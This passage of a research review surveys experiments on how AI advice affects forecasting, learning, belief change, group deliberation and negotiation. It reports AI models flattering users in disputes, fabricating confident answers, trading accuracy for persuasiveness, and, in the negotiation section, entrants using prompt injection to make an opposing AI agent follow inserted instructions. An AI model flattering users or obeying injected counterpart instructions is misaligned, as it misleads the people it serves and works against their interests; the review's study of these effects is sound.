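Incentives look the most important of the three. A tool that helps negotiators find a treaty is useful mainly when they want one, and the MIT model became useless to the United States once a government that did not want the treaty took office. Trust can also disappear when the government changes. Particular American negotiators had come to trust the model, but their successors had no reason to feel bound by that.

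Rivals need a model that all sides trust, because otherwise each would bring its own. Inside a single organisation, a tool may need only one powerful supporter. Several officials told Samotin and colleagues that analysts would start using forecasts as soon as a senior official demanded to see them. But that support would last only while the official stayed in the job.

These comparisons rest on a few cases. Failed models probably attract fewer articles than successful ones, so treaty models may look more successful than they were. The tools also differed in many ways besides the three in the table. The pattern still matters for plans such as Forethought's, because a better adviser would not by itself supply any of the three. AI might help with trust, since it can explain its reasons and answer objections, which neither a risk score nor a market price can do.

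The simplest remedy is to require people to respond to the advice. Sixty per cent of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed supported a rule that analysts must mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. This resembles the hospital systems that prompt doctors for a reason. Others feared that analysts would treat the rule as a formality, and their worry seems justified, since judges in Kentucky could satisfy a similar rule with a few words. The rule would probably work better if someone later compared the reasons with what happened, but that would create the record of mistakes that some managers feared.

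## Experiments on individual judgment with AI

In experiments with AI chatbots, people accept advice they should have doubted more often than they reject advice they should have taken. Doctors who dismissed hospital alerts and intelligence agencies that left accurate forecasts out of their reports made the opposite mistake. A good assistant usually improves people's work while they have it. Once they lose it, some do worse than people who never had one, and others keep part of what they gained.

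### Forecasting with an assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people six questions about future events and let them consult an AI assistant. They instructed one group's assistant to reason like a superforecaster, one of the unusually accurate people whom forecasting tournaments identify, and another group's to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened before. A control group got a weaker model that offered no forecasts. Forecasts by people with either of the stronger assistants were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than the control group's.

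The assistant with bad instructions was surprisingly helpful, perhaps because people benefited mainly from its knowledge of the subject or from having any number to start from. The exact figures deserve little weight, because one unusual question strongly affected them. Without it, the gains were 41 per cent for the good assistant and 29 per cent for the bad one.

Even the smaller gains are larger than those the Good Judgment Project's volunteers got from a short training, though the two projects used different questions and control groups. The volunteers kept their gains for months without a tool, whereas Schoenegger and colleagues measured people's performance only while they had AI help.

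How well the AI does alone also matters. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 analysis of 106 experiments found that people using AI did better than people working unaided, but on average worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to beat both only where the person alone was better than the AI. Meehl's broken-leg example suggests why, since someone who is worse than a tool at a task will usually also be bad at telling when to overrule it.

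AI has become much better since those experiments, so people probably now worsen its answers on many tasks where they used to improve them. People probably still contribute something to open-ended work, such as the research tasks on which no model has yet met the standard Epoch sets for its own staff.

### When the assistant is wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on whether AI makes people answer questions they would otherwise have declined to answer. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the AI would make up an answer. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always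 wrong.

In the experiment with the largest effect, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions, compared with 3 per cent for people who could ask the AI. The other four experiments had the same pattern, including one that showed people the AI's advice without their asking. When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5 per cent of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2 per cent. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given the AI's wrong answers to questions they would have got right without it.

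One experiment also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI, their average confidence was 30 and they got 28 per cent right, so as a group they were realistic about how little they knew. With AI, their average confidence was 76 and they got 10 per cent right.

In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so it made sense to answer only if they were more than 50 per cent sure. In one of these, people without AI got 27 per cent of the questions right, declined to answer 41 per cent and got the other 32 per cent wrong, losing about half a cent per question. People with AI got 16 per cent right, declined only 8 per cent and lost about 6 cents per question. The money made people with AI more careful, since a similar group with nothing at stake asked for advice more often and got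 only 11 per cent right.

Because Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions that the AI would get wrong, their experiments cannot show whether AI makes people more or less accurate overall. Someone who gets 27.5 per cent of the questions right alone would do better by copying any assistant that is right more often, and the participants had little reason to think this one was less accurate than that. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers to the same degree. With such an AI, answering more often would mostly be sensible.

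Other experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond film trivia. In work described by Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave secretly varied an AI system's accuracy. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither payment for accuracy nor time pressure eliminated the pattern.

Professionals can make the same mistake in their own field. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment that gave 758 people realistic management consulting tasks. On 18 tasks within the AI's abilities, people with AI worked faster and produced better answers. On one complex problem that the researchers had chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities, people with AI were 19 per cent less likely to find the correct solution than people without it.

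Together, these experiments show that people are bad at spotting wrong advice from AI. They don't show that using AI makes people worse at spotting it over time, which would be stronger evidence against the idea that AI will make people wiser.

### Deferring to a prediction that nobody made

People may also defer to an AI system that gives them no advice. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four experiments with 1,305 people, most of whom had to choose between taking two boxes and taking only one. Box A held $1. Participants were told that Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both, though no AI system had actually made a prediction. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. In the largest experiment, between 42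 and 45 per cent of people took only Box B, compared with 15 per cent when they thought a random process had decided what was in it.

Philosophers call this choice Newcomb's problem and still disagree about it. For someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, taking Box B alone makes sense only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. If it is right with probability p, Box B alone pays 3p on average and both boxes pay 1 + 3(1 − p), which are equal when p is 2/3. Participants guessed that the AI was right about 62 per cent of the time, although nobody had told them how accurate it was. At 62 per cent, Box B alone is worth $1.86 and both boxes are worth $2.14, so the average participant's estimate was too low to justify giving up the dollar.

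People also defer in this way to predictions by human experts. Naito and Shirado tested written scenarios with the same structure, such as a choice about a job interview. People gave up the sure benefit in 11 per cent of cases when there was no prediction, 27 per cent when an AI had made one and 37 per cent when a human expert had. AI differs mainly in how many people it can reach, and in how slowly some of them learn from its failures. Over five rounds, people saw the AI predict every time that they would take both boxes, yet 31 per cent still took only Box B in the last round.

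### After people lose the tool

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials, which recruited 1,222 people, of how well people work alone after using AI. In the first trial, everyone worked on 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5, an AI model, in a sidebar. It had already been given each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by asking. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The session took about 13 minutes. The second trial repeated this with better controls, and the third used reading comprehension.

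| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, better controls | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerated the harm, because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed people who were weak at fractions from the control group, but such people in the AI group could stay in by copying the AI's answers. The second trial screened everyone with a short test beforehand and found a much smaller gap.

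Skipping a problem carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat it as a sign that people had stopped trying. In each trial, the AI group's extra skipping equals about half of the gap in correct answers. A loss of persistence could therefore explain at most about half of the effect, even if people would have solved every problem they skipped. Much of the rest may come from the AI group's lack of practice, since the control group had just worked through every problem unaided.

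How people used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal. In the second trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for people who had asked for hints and 77 per cent for the control group. The three groups had scored about the same on the test beforehand. But people chose how to use the AI, and nobody's pay depended on how well they did, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task. Liu and colleagues also tested everyone immediately, so the effect could have worn off by the next day.

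*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that compared two chatbot designs in real lessons at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics in one of three ways. One group used textbooks and notes, another used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third used a version of that chatbot that encouraged students to work through the problem. The trial involved about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, and covered about 15 per cent of the semester's material.

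The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but students who had used it scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group in a later exam without AI. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and avoided most of this harm. But as Tsipursky points out, students who had used it did not do significantly better in the exam than the textbook group. A school that judged the guided tutor by practice scores would therefore have greatly overestimated how much it helped students learn.

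The harm can last for weeks. *Using A.I. Might Reduce Your Mental Fitness* (Wei, 2026) describes a trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates studied with or without ChatGPT and took a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT users got 57.5 per cent right, and the others got 68.5 per cent. The trial had only about 85 students, so the true gap could plausibly be about 4 to 18 points. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* also reports signs of lost skill among working doctors and software engineers.

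### Trials in which people kept what they had learned

The best evidence of a lasting gain comes from inexperienced workers. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI system to suggest replies during chats with customers. The study found that the system raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, with larger gains for new and less skilled agents. Agents who had the system from the start were as productive after two months as agents without it were after eight to ten.

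The system sometimes crashed, which let the researchers see how agents did without it. During crashes, agents who had used it for only a month were hardly any faster than before they got it, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. This improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely, which suggests that copying doesn't always prevent learning. An agent who tries a suggested reply sees at once how the customer reacts, whereas a student who copies a fraction learns only that the answer was right.

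The study was not a randomised trial, and its evidence from crashes is weaker than its evidence for the headline gain. Crashes were rare and did not happen at random. The researchers could measure only how long chats lasted during crashes, and a short chat may leave the customer's problem unsolved. The most experienced agents gained little, and the quality of their work fell slightly by some measures.

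Several randomised trials have found that students learn more with AI when it gives hints or chooses exercises. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) tested 274 people on mathematics. Those who got hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who got no help. ChatGPT's hints did at least as well as those written by human tutors. In another trial, a tutor based on the model GPT-4o personalised practice problems for high-school students. It raised their final test scores by 0.15 standard deviations, according to gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations*. That would move an average student past about 6 per cent of the others.

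Researchers have reported similar benefits in other subjects. Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, replaced ordinary homework with interactive GPT-4 sessions for students learning English. Fischer, Rau and Rilke, in a 2025 paper on Stanford SCALE's list of research on AI in education, found that AI tutoring improved learning without reducing the effort students put into reading. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* concludes from recent trials that AI tutoring systems can produce learning gains, but warns that many claims go beyond what good evidence supports.

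Given these results, it is hard to argue that AI help always weakens people. They are better evidence about school subjects than about judgment, because a tutor can know the right answer to an algebra problem in advance. No comparable trial has taught people to choose better goals or to recognise when an AI system is wrong.

### Changing minds about conspiracies

In a 2024 experiment, talking to an AI system reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was undiminished two months later. This is one of the few lasting effects on individual judgment found in trials of AI. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who ran that experiment, repeated it with 2,193 Americans to find out why it worked (*Just the Facts*, 2026).

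Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. An AI model summarised the belief in one statement, and the participant rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. After the conversation, they rated it again. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| What happened in the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
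| **First experiment (1,290 people)** | |
| AI argued against the belief, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| AI tried to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants thought of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI tried to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (903 people)** | |
| AI argued against the belief, as in 2024 | 14.6 |
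| AI sent a single message | 11.8 |
| AI talked about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Friendliness, a neutral image and a long conversation all seem to matter less than good evidence about the particular reasons a person gives. But the first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so these other features might still have a modest effect. People with little trust in AI also changed their minds, though somewhat less than people who trusted it more.

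One worry about Shulman's argument is that committed believers would gain most from an honest adviser but are the least willing to consult one. The experiments partly address this. Participants who called the theory very important to their worldview still lowered their belief by about 8 points, which shows that committed believers respond to evidence when presented with it. But the researchers had recruited and paid them to have the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether committed believers would seek out evidence themselves.

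Most participants also continued to believe the theory. In the second experiment, average belief after the full conversation was still 66 out of 100, and 23 per cent of those who had leaned towards the theory ended up leaning against it. Costello and colleagues measured these changes immediately, so the evidence for lasting change still comes from the 2024 experiment. Replications by other teams would strengthen the finding.

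The effect makes people's beliefs more accurate only if the AI's facts are true. In the 2024 experiment, a professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged more than 99 per cent of them true. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Both worked largely by getting the models to make more factual claims. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

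The two sets of findings are consistent because people respond to what looks like evidence, and most of them cannot check it during a conversation. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory because of ten true facts has reasoned well, but they would have reasoned in much the same way if three of the facts had been false. A human arguing the other side may not be able to counter the AI's influence, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that AI is more persuasive than experts in written conversation. Whether AI persuasion improves judgment therefore depends mostly on whether developers reward AI for being accurate or for being persuasive.

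### What decides whether AI helps or harms

Whether the AI gives the answer before the person has tried seems to matter most for learning. The Turkish trial is the strongest evidence, because it randomly assigned students to two versions of the same model and only the version that gave answers freely did serious harm. Kumar and colleagues found in 2023 that students who attempted mathematics problems before seeing an AI's explanation learned more. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) argues that AI mentoring can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning if it withholds answers and asks them to reflect on their methods.

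The customer-support agents are an exception, since they learned from suggestions they could have copied word for word. Tsipursky suggests that people learn when they have to adapt the advice and see what happens next, and stop learning when copying an answer finishes the task. This would explain both results, but no trial has directly varied these conditions.

A better model may not make much difference by itself. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which combined many earlier studies, found no significant difference in effect between older and newer versions of ChatGPT, between kinds of learning task, or between short and long interventions. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, but it doesn't support the idea that the problem will disappear as models improve.

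Whether AI improves people's decisions depends mostly on how often it is right on the question at hand and whether they can tell. Telling people to be careful, or paying them for accuracy, probably helps only a little. An incentive of ten cents per answer made participants consult the AI less, but they still lost money by following it. An assistant that said "I don't know" when it was unsure might help more, because users wouldn't have to work that out themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test this, and AI models still tend not to say when they are unsure.

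Developers may have no reason to choose the better designs. Denton, Davani and colleagues argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) that companies train models largely on users' immediate reactions, which cannot reflect the loss of a skill months later. A student in a hurry may well rate a chatbot higher if it simply gives the answer. Short-term results do not always favor the worse design, since the guided tutor in Turkey led to better scores than the ordinary chatbot in both practice and the exam. But a student whose tutor refuses to give the answer can open another chatbot that will. Liu and colleagues therefore doubt that teaching modes and limits on use can do more than reduce the problem.

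No controlled trial has yet run long enough to settle whether any of these effects does lasting good or harm. Most of the experiments tested people within minutes, Barcaui waited 45 days, and the 2024 experiment on conspiracy beliefs followed people for two months.

The longest relevant study is observational. Wei describes a working paper in which Stromberg, Lei and Wu tracked 26,811 Chinese school students for 30 months and compared how their marks changed after they started using AI. Homework scores rose by 18 per cent, and homework time fell by 30 per cent. But monthly exam scores fell by 20 per cent within six months, and the full loss in entrance exams appeared only after about two years. The students chose when to start, and some may have turned to AI because they were already losing interest in school, so AI may not have caused all of the decline. Even if AI caused only half of it,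 a trial that ended after one term would have missed much of the damage.

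## Experiments with AI in groups, disputes and negotiations

In experiments, AI has helped people who disagree find wording that most of them accept, and has proposed trades that made both sides better off. But when people bargained through AI agents, those with the better agent sometimes got more. Flattering AI advice made people less willing to end a quarrel. Almost nobody has tested whether AI helps people keep a deal when they would gain by breaking it.

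### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

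1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons for it.
2. A language model uses these paragraphs to draft many possible statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election, and shows the members the drafts that do best.
5. The members rank these themselves, then privately criticise the winner.
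6. The machine uses the criticisms to write new drafts and runs the simulated election again. The members rank the results, then choose between the old winner and the new one.

The simulated election can favour a compromise that few members rank first. Suppose two members want draft A, two want draft C, and one wants draft B, which everyone else ranks second. B beats A by three votes to two, because C's supporters prefer B to A, and it beats C by the same margin. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that this election contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements that people endorsed.

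### Better than amateur mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, with one member of each group acting as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement that their group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest lead, and none of the mediators were professionals. But the machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

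The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group that splits three to two scores 20 and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change.

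Opinions converged in a similar way in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from anything specific to AI. If so, AI mainly helps by making mediation, a scarce service, cheap.

The machine reached agreement with statements that reflected the minority view. On average, 29 per cent of a divided group held that view, and the first statements gave it a weight of 29 per cent. After members criticised those statements, the weight rose to 36 per cent. Members' own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

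In 2023 the machine also mediated an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population. Agreement rose again, and there was some evidence that opinions in different groups shifted in the same direction on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60 to 75 per cent, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

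### Agreeing on a text and bearing a cost

Participants in these experiments didn't have to give anything up. People can agree that fewer criminals should go to prison without agreeing to live next to a hostel for released prisoners. Tessler and colleagues also accept that members may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, even if they don't fully share its view. Such a statement is useful to a group writing a report, but it would not tell the eight households with the shared well which of them should let their lawns go dry.

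Other critics object to the goal of maximising consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that a system built for this goal may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that choosing what to maximise and how to combine preferences already implies a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical results but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democratic discussion. People write to the Habermas Machine in private, so they have little chance to form such relationships.

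Agreement among citizens may also have little effect on what governments do. *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (Nyhan and Titiunik, 2024), published in the same issue of *Science* as the 2024 experiments, argues that preventing democratic decline also requires attention to "political institutions, electoral rules, and the behaviour of elites" (quoted in Ball, *Can science save democracy?*).

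No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison with human mediators by the end of 2026. Public bodies have started using related tools, but without control groups. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how AI helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute. The case shows that AI lets officials take in more opinions than they could read themselves, but not that it leads to better decisions or fewer disputes.

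Weinberg warns that AI summaries tend to make people sound more united than they are. If 200 out of 10,000 comments say that a transit plan would harm one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may reduce them to a general point about "community impact". *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports a similar bias when AI models re-enact human discussions. The Habermas Machine partly guards against this because group members vote on each statement and can object to it. But people who send comments to a city council usually don't check the summary.

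Checking every draft would take thousands of people a great deal of time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators still require participants to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would save time, but people might no longer change their minds, which was one of the main benefits found in the 2024 experiments. Someone whose AI representative had reached a compromise might see no reason to accept it.

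### Seven minutes of questions before a discussion

AI can also prepare people for a discussion without taking part in it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. Beforehand, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew, what they were only assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

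The groups that had talked to the chatbot had better discussions than those given the video (by 0.31 standard deviations) or the written questions (by 0.27). The gain over the video would move an average group past about 12 per cent of the others. The improvement came from groups whose members disagreed. It seems to reflect better-justified arguments, more respect for counterarguments and more effort to find agreement.

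The AI was absent during the discussions, so participants kept the improvement without its help, though they only had to do so for a few minutes. One weakness is that the AI model that had asked the questions also rated the discussions, so it may have favoured the style of reasoning it had encouraged. Checks against another model and a sample of human ratings supported the scores. Li and colleagues did not measure whether better discussions led to better decisions.

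### Practising on an artificial opponent

People avoid political opponents partly because they misjudge them. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,960 Democrats and Republicans that tested whether talking to a chatbot posing as a typical opponent would help. Participants found the chatbot much less unpleasant than a human opponent. On average, they disliked a three-minute talk with a human opponent as much as 9.7 minutes of contemplating their own death, compared with 5.1 minutes for the chatbot.

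In one of the experiments, Democrats who talked with a "Republican" chatbot for ten minutes then rated Republicans at 29 on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had chatted with an AI about cats and dogs, or played a video game, rated them at 17. In another experiment, members of both parties chose between talking to a real member of the other party and thinking about death for three minutes, and had to do whichever they chose. Of those who had talked to a chatbot playing a member of the other party, 67 per cent chose the conversation, compared with 61 per cent of those who had chatted about pets.

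Most of the increase in warmth disappeared within a week. When the two experiments that followed up with participants are combined, the remaining effect is 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 5 per cent of the others.

The chatbots also exaggerated the views of the partisans they played. On a five-point scale of support for environmentally friendly shopping, real Republicans averaged 3.7, while the chatbot playing a Republican scored 3.1. It still made Democrats' estimates of Republican support more accurate, because their original guesses were even lower. People with a more realistic view of their opponents would have less to learn from the chatbot, and it might even make their view less accurate.

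Other trials suggest that the content of the conversation matters more than whether AI is involved. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots that defied partisan expectations, either as an ally who disagreed or as an opponent who agreed. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared arguing with a chatbot to writing an essay alone, and reports that the effect on attitudes to the other side depended on the design of the exercise. AI can also help while people talk to each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) gave some people suggested messages during group chats about politics and let them change groups between rounds. As its title says, this help can make people less likely to sort themselves by opinion.

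### AI agents that bargain for people

Negotiation experiments can measure both how much a deal is worth in total and how much of that each side gets. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest, in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. All the negotiators ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and each bargained with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. One task was to agree on the price of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The others, a lease and a job offer, involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on whatever mattered less to them.

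Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, they also created more total value and earned more for themselves. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents took less than cold ones, and dominant agents took more. For example, a warm agent that reached a deal in 90 of 100 negotiations and earned 50 from each deal would earn 4,500 in total, while a tough agent that reached 70 deals and earned 60 from each would earn 4,200.

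This is encouraging for cooperation because the friendlier agent can also be the more profitable one. Less encouragingly, some entrants succeeded with prompt injection, which means inserting instructions into a message so that the other side's AI follows them. That tactic helps one side take more without creating any value.

In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people traded in groups and could use AI as an adviser, as a coach or as a delegate that acted for them. In all three cases, trades that started with an AI-assisted offer produced larger joint gains than trades people proposed unaided. The delegates did not exploit people who had no AI, and those people earned more on average than the ones who used a delegate in the same games.

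The adviser produced no overall gain for the group, even though people using it had about as many offers accepted as the delegates did, and those offers were about as valuable. Helping people make good offers is apparently not always enough to make the whole group better off.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent a week in December 2025 trading real belongings for 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office, who each had a budget of $100, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Some agents ran on Opus and others on Haiku, a weaker model. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the deals were worth just over $4,000 in total. On average, sellers with Opus earned $2.68 more per item and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less.

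The average deal was worth about $22, so the advantage was more than a tenth of the price. Opus also completed about two more deals per person, which may have created some extra value, but any gain in price came at the other side's expense. People with the weaker agent did not notice that they were losing out, so they would have had no reason to complain or switch to a better model. The amounts were small, and employees of an AI company are not typical customers, but the same disadvantage could be expensive in a negotiation over rent or wages.

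People may also get worse deals simply because they use an AI agent. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled as AI earned less than players labelled as human, mainly because they got worse terms in the agreements they joined. Players labelled as AI acting for a person also earned less. The experiment tested only the label, so it does not show how well a real AI agent would have bargained.

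### How flattery prolongs quarrels

Many people ask a chatbot about a quarrel without telling the other person. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases.

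They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being in a dispute where the forum had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, after flattery | Willingness to repair the relationship, after flattery |
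|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who received flattering advice with people who received critical advice. In letters to the other person, 50 per cent of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the criticised group. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect. Telling people that the advice came from an AI rather than a human made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect.

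The experiments had no group that received no advice, so they cannot show whether flattery is worse than not asking at all. Part of the gap could come from critical advice making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Some participants in the real conflicts may also have been right, in which case growing more confident was not a mistake. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they made peace.

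But people rated the harmful, flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and in the first and third experiments they were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the same adviser again. Some called the adviser "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view. Training models on users' ratings would therefore tend to make quarrels harder to settle, even if nobody intended it.

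The effect could be worse if both people in a quarrel consult a flattering AI. Each would become more certain of being right, and there might be no terms that both would accept, as in Fearon's example of two states that each overestimate their chances of winning a war. Cheng and colleagues gave AI advice to only one side, so this is a guess.

### Promises are almost untested

Sorted by the obstacle to agreement that they address, most of these experiments are about finding common ground.

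| Obstacle | Experiment | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Finding common ground | Habermas Machine | Groups agreed more, but had nothing to divide |
| Finding common ground | Li and colleagues | Groups had better discussions |
| Finding common ground | Vaccaro and colleagues | Warm agents raised joint gains, dominant ones took more of each deal |
| Finding common ground | *Choose Your Agent* | Joint gains per trade rose, and people without AI shared in them |
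| Finding common ground | Project Deal | People with the stronger model took more |
| Finding common ground | Cheng and colleagues | Flattery made agreement less likely |
| Sharing information | Lira Luttges and colleagues | Both parties judged each other more accurately |
| Keeping promises | None | Unknown |

The evidence on sharing information concerns facts that nobody was hiding, such as ordinary Republicans' views on green products. None of these experiments tested whether an AI intermediary could help with real secrets, such as war plans.

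None of these experiments tested whether the parties would keep promises they had reason to break, either. The Habermas Machine's groups went home after endorsing a statement, and the competition's negotiations ended when the agents made a deal. Anthropic's employees worked together, so they had good reason to hand over what their agents had sold.

The closest evidence comes from games in which people delegate a choice to a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), which Naito and Shirado cite, Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead give a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five were honest. Apparently, people are more willing to profit from a false report when they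 can set a vague goal instead of lying themselves.

An older experiment, by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch in 2019, was more hopeful. People cooperated more when they programmed a self-driving car in advance than when they made the same choices as its driver. The two results may differ because of how explicit people had to be. In Köbis and colleagues' work, about three-quarters of people stayed honest when they had to write the exact rule for the machine to follow. If explicitness is the reason, AI agents might keep promises better when their owners have to spell out what the agents will do than when the owners can just tell them to get a good result.

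This would not be hard to test. Two people could make a deal, and the experimenter could then change the game so that one of them would profit by breaking it. Some pairs would rely only on each other's promises, while others would have an AI agent that held a deposit or carried out the deal automatically. Comparing how many deals were kept in each group would show whether AI can help with a commitment problem, at least for small sums and between parties who cannot switch the agent off.

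## Whether better reasoning makes people morally better

The households that settled their dispute over the well and then diverted a farmer's stream cooperated successfully but treated an outsider badly. Some people expect AI to help with this problem too, because they think bad conduct often comes from false beliefs and poor reasoning. That would work only if people who reason better also reached better moral views and acted on them.

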